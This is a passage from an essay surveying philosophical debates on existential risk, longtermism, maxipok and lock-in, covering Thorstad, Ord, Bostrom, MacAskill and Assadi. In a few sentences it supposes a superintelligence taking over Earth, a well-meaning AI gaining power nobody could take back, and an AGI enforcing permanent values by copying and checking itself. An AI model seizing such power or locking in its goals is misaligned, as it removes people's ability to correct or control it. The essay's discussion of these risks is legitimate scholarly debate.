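Supporters of this reply therefore have to show that the danger will pass soon and that the risk will then be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have.

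Existential risk is supposed to be high now because technology is so powerful, but future technology will presumably be more powerful still. This is in tension with expecting risk to be low soon. Thorstad examines three reasons for thinking that we will become safe anyway.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad asks how much difference this could make, using greater unity between countries as an example. A world government that cared about everybody would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population. Compared with India or China, which each have over 15 per cent, it would have less than seven times as much. That would help, but the argument needs a far larger reduction in risk than this would bring.

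The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most people in the field come from technology. Safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For instance, somebody could use a system for deflecting asteroids to send one towards the Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, while people who worry about existential risk complain that governments spend far too little.

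Space settlement would protect humanity from a disaster that struck only one planet. But Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at only about one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence that had taken over Earth would fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars.

He discusses all three reasons carefully but leaves out artificial intelligence, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious gap, because many of the people he is arguing against think AI could end the dangerous period as well as cause a catastrophe. A powerful and well-meaning AI might manage every other risk, but to do so permanently it would probably need power that nobody could take back.

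### How sure do we have to be?

The reply *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes risks that continue for as long as we are exposed to them from risks we face only during a transition. Nuclear war is a continuing risk because every year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of it. Creating the first superintelligence may be a risk we face only once. If so, it is misleading to assume that every later century will have the same AI risk as this one. But surviving the transition wouldn't protect us from engineered viruses or nuclear weapons unless the AI helped to control them.

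The reply also points out that when the risk of extinction is uncertain, nearly all the expected value over long periods comes from the possibility that the risk is low. The British review of climate economics that Bostrom cited assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of survival is about 37 per cent. If the two rates are equally likely to be right, our chance is the average of the two probabilities, about 18 per cent. Averaging the rates instead would give only about 0.4 per cent.

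This helps to answer Thorstad. Supporters of prevention need only reasonable grounds for giving the danger a fair chance of passing, not proof that it will. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure our long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk falls to one in a million per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 800*v*, even if the other 95 per cent adds nothing.

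However, nobody has good evidence for either input. When a commenter asked why the probability should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author called it "just my subjective judgement". At 0.1 per cent, the gain in my example falls from 800*v* to 16*v*. The gain also depends on the one in a million figure for later risk, which is lower than I would feel confident predicting for a civilisation with unknown technology.

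*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes a similar approach. It supposes a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these make prevention only a hundred times less valuable, which still leaves 10⁵⁰ of Bostrom's 10⁵² possible lives. The arithmetic is correct, but it brings back the worry about tiny chances of enormous value. A 5 per cent chance of lasting safety is easier to take seriously, because we often act on probabilities of that size.

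Thorstad's result is the biggest problem for people who are confident that the present risk is high but have no explanation for why it would fall. He limits his conclusion, allowing that some prevention may be worth its cost for people alive today.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Even a long, safe future could turn out much better or worse. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning supports anything that improves humanity's long-term future, and that reducing existential risk is only one way to do this. Another is a trajectory change, which improves it in some way other than preventing existential catastrophe. *Past and future trajectory changes* specifies that such a change must be "sticky", meaning that its effects last.

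Permanently improving a good future by 1 per cent is worth about as much as reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point. This comparison doesn't depend much on how long the future lasts. In Thorstad's simple model with a 20 per cent risk, the improvement is worth 0.04*v* and the reduction in risk is worth 0.05*v*. His argument therefore lowers the value of both and gives only a slight advantage to preventing extinction.

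William MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed Beckstead's objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published in January 2026. They divide the benefit of any action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be our chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we waste the time or money we have, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we act. Counting an existential catastrophe as zero, the benefit is

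(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

They call the first part existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

To show how the two can conflict, they imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable.

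| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding extinction | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if we avoid it | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the government lowers the value of the future by 0.04. Maxipok still recommends it, because the rule is based only on the chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp feared, since the attempt to prevent extinction makes the world permanently worse.

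The example depends on its invented numbers. The world government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. It could also be worth having if the 1 per cent risk recurred every century, because humanity would have only a 94 per cent chance of surviving six centuries, and a guaranteed future worth 0.95 would be slightly better. If the danger were temporary, though, governments would do better to seek an arrangement that expired when the danger passed.

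### Are all futures nearly worthless or nearly perfect?

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that any future will be either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If that were true, following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake, because we could improve our prospects only by making the good kind of future more likely. They quote Bostrom as writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

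Bostrom suggests that many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. A society that achieved 1 per cent of what was possible might go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is right and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

People in a very rich society might run out of selfish ways to spend money and give the rest to moral causes, but some selfish desires have no obvious limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own more galaxies than anyone else. Moral causes can also be mistaken. A civilisation might build temples across the galaxy to a god who doesn't exist. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary on the EA Forum, thinks people who sincerely want to do what is right would tend to agree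 once they shared their evidence. That might make their futures similar, though not necessarily good.

Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion people were free, at peace and very happy, with nature restored and hardly any suffering, few of us would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If value levels off around this point, most civilisations that survive might get close to the maximum.

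For this to work, the limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that we aren't already close to it. MacAskill and Assadi also find it implausible that there is a similar limit to how *bad* a future can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and we could do a great deal of good by making one less bad. If only good futures have a limit, even a minute chance of suffering across the reachable universe could make humanity's survival undesirable in expectation. Maxipok wouldn't follow from that, though this part of their reply also relies on tiny probabilities.

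The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so any future not devoted to that use would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi quote Bertrand Russell saying he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey they cite, more than half the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and weight increase much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, which seems reasonable because a survey of human experiences is weak evidence about minds that don't exist yet.

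Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than others, different groups might control different parts of space. If half of them used their resources in the best way and half wasted them, the future would achieve about 50 per cent of its possible value, and giving the better groups slightly more territory would raise that slightly. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that with a vast number of groups, the average would hardly vary and would be hard to influence, so preventing extinction before space was divided would matter most. This objection is good if the groups develop independently, but weaker if they all inherit their values and institutions from the few governments or companies that get there first.

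### Lock-in as a rival priority

Improving humanity's trajectory is worth an astronomical amount only if the improvement lasts. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in, which makes certain values, institutions or distributions of power effectively permanent, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They therefore reject the sceptical view that everything except extinction will eventually be forgotten, as most empires have been.

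It could happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A government could tell an AGI to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike human officials, the system could make exact copies of itself and check them against stored originals to make sure its goals hadn't changed. It could also happen through space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first claim territory may keep it indefinitely.

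Lock-in also lets short-lived events have permanent effects. A dictator might take power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AGI arrives.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that expire unless governments renew them or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They also suggest trying to improve the decisions themselves, by preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI or by encouraging widespread moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. They want to prioritise every "grand challenge", meaning a set of decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Preventing extinction would remain a priority, but it would compete with more alternatives.

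Bostrom doesn't seem to have replied to the paper, although he answered Beckstead in 2013. He wrote that the analysis of existential risk he left out of his 2026 work on superintelligence "might never get done". Other people have defended his rule in the comments on *Against Maxipok*. One points out that Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, so an example where it fails doesn't refute it. To replace it, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that people who followed their advice would usually do better.

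The same commenter suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which perhaps *most* lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would leave it less than a tenth as good. Those would count as existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would try to prevent them anyway. Nobody has much evidence about whether this is true. Part of the disagreement is about labels. A lock-in that left 40 per cent of the future's value would be existential if the threshold were a loss of half, as Greaves allows, but not if it were a loss of 90 per cent. Moving the threshold changes which part of the formula the benefit belongs to, but not the total. The world government's 5 per cent loss wouldn't be existential on either threshold.

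A more practical defence of maxipok is that it is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should govern it permanently. One sample debate question in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, March 2025) was whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as reducing extinction risk. Delaying lock-in may come closest, because people can agree to postpone a decision without agreeing on what it should be, but anyone who expects to win has an incentive not to wait.

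Trying to improve a lock-in also raises Cremer and Kemp's question of who decides. MacAskill and Assadi want "responsible, humble and morally-motivated actors" to design the institutions that become permanent. Almost everybody would agree with that description, but they would disagree about who fits it.

It is also uncertain whether a lock-in would last long enough. One of the commenters argues that an AGI would keep learning about the world, and that new evidence could change how it understood even goals it was supposed to keep. A locked-in regime with just a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century would last about 10,000 years on average, or 0.001 per cent of a billion years. Unlike extinction, a lock-in has to be maintained. For it to shape most of a billion-year future, its chance of collapse would have to stay close to zero for millions of centuries, just as the risk of extinction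 would for humanity to survive that long.
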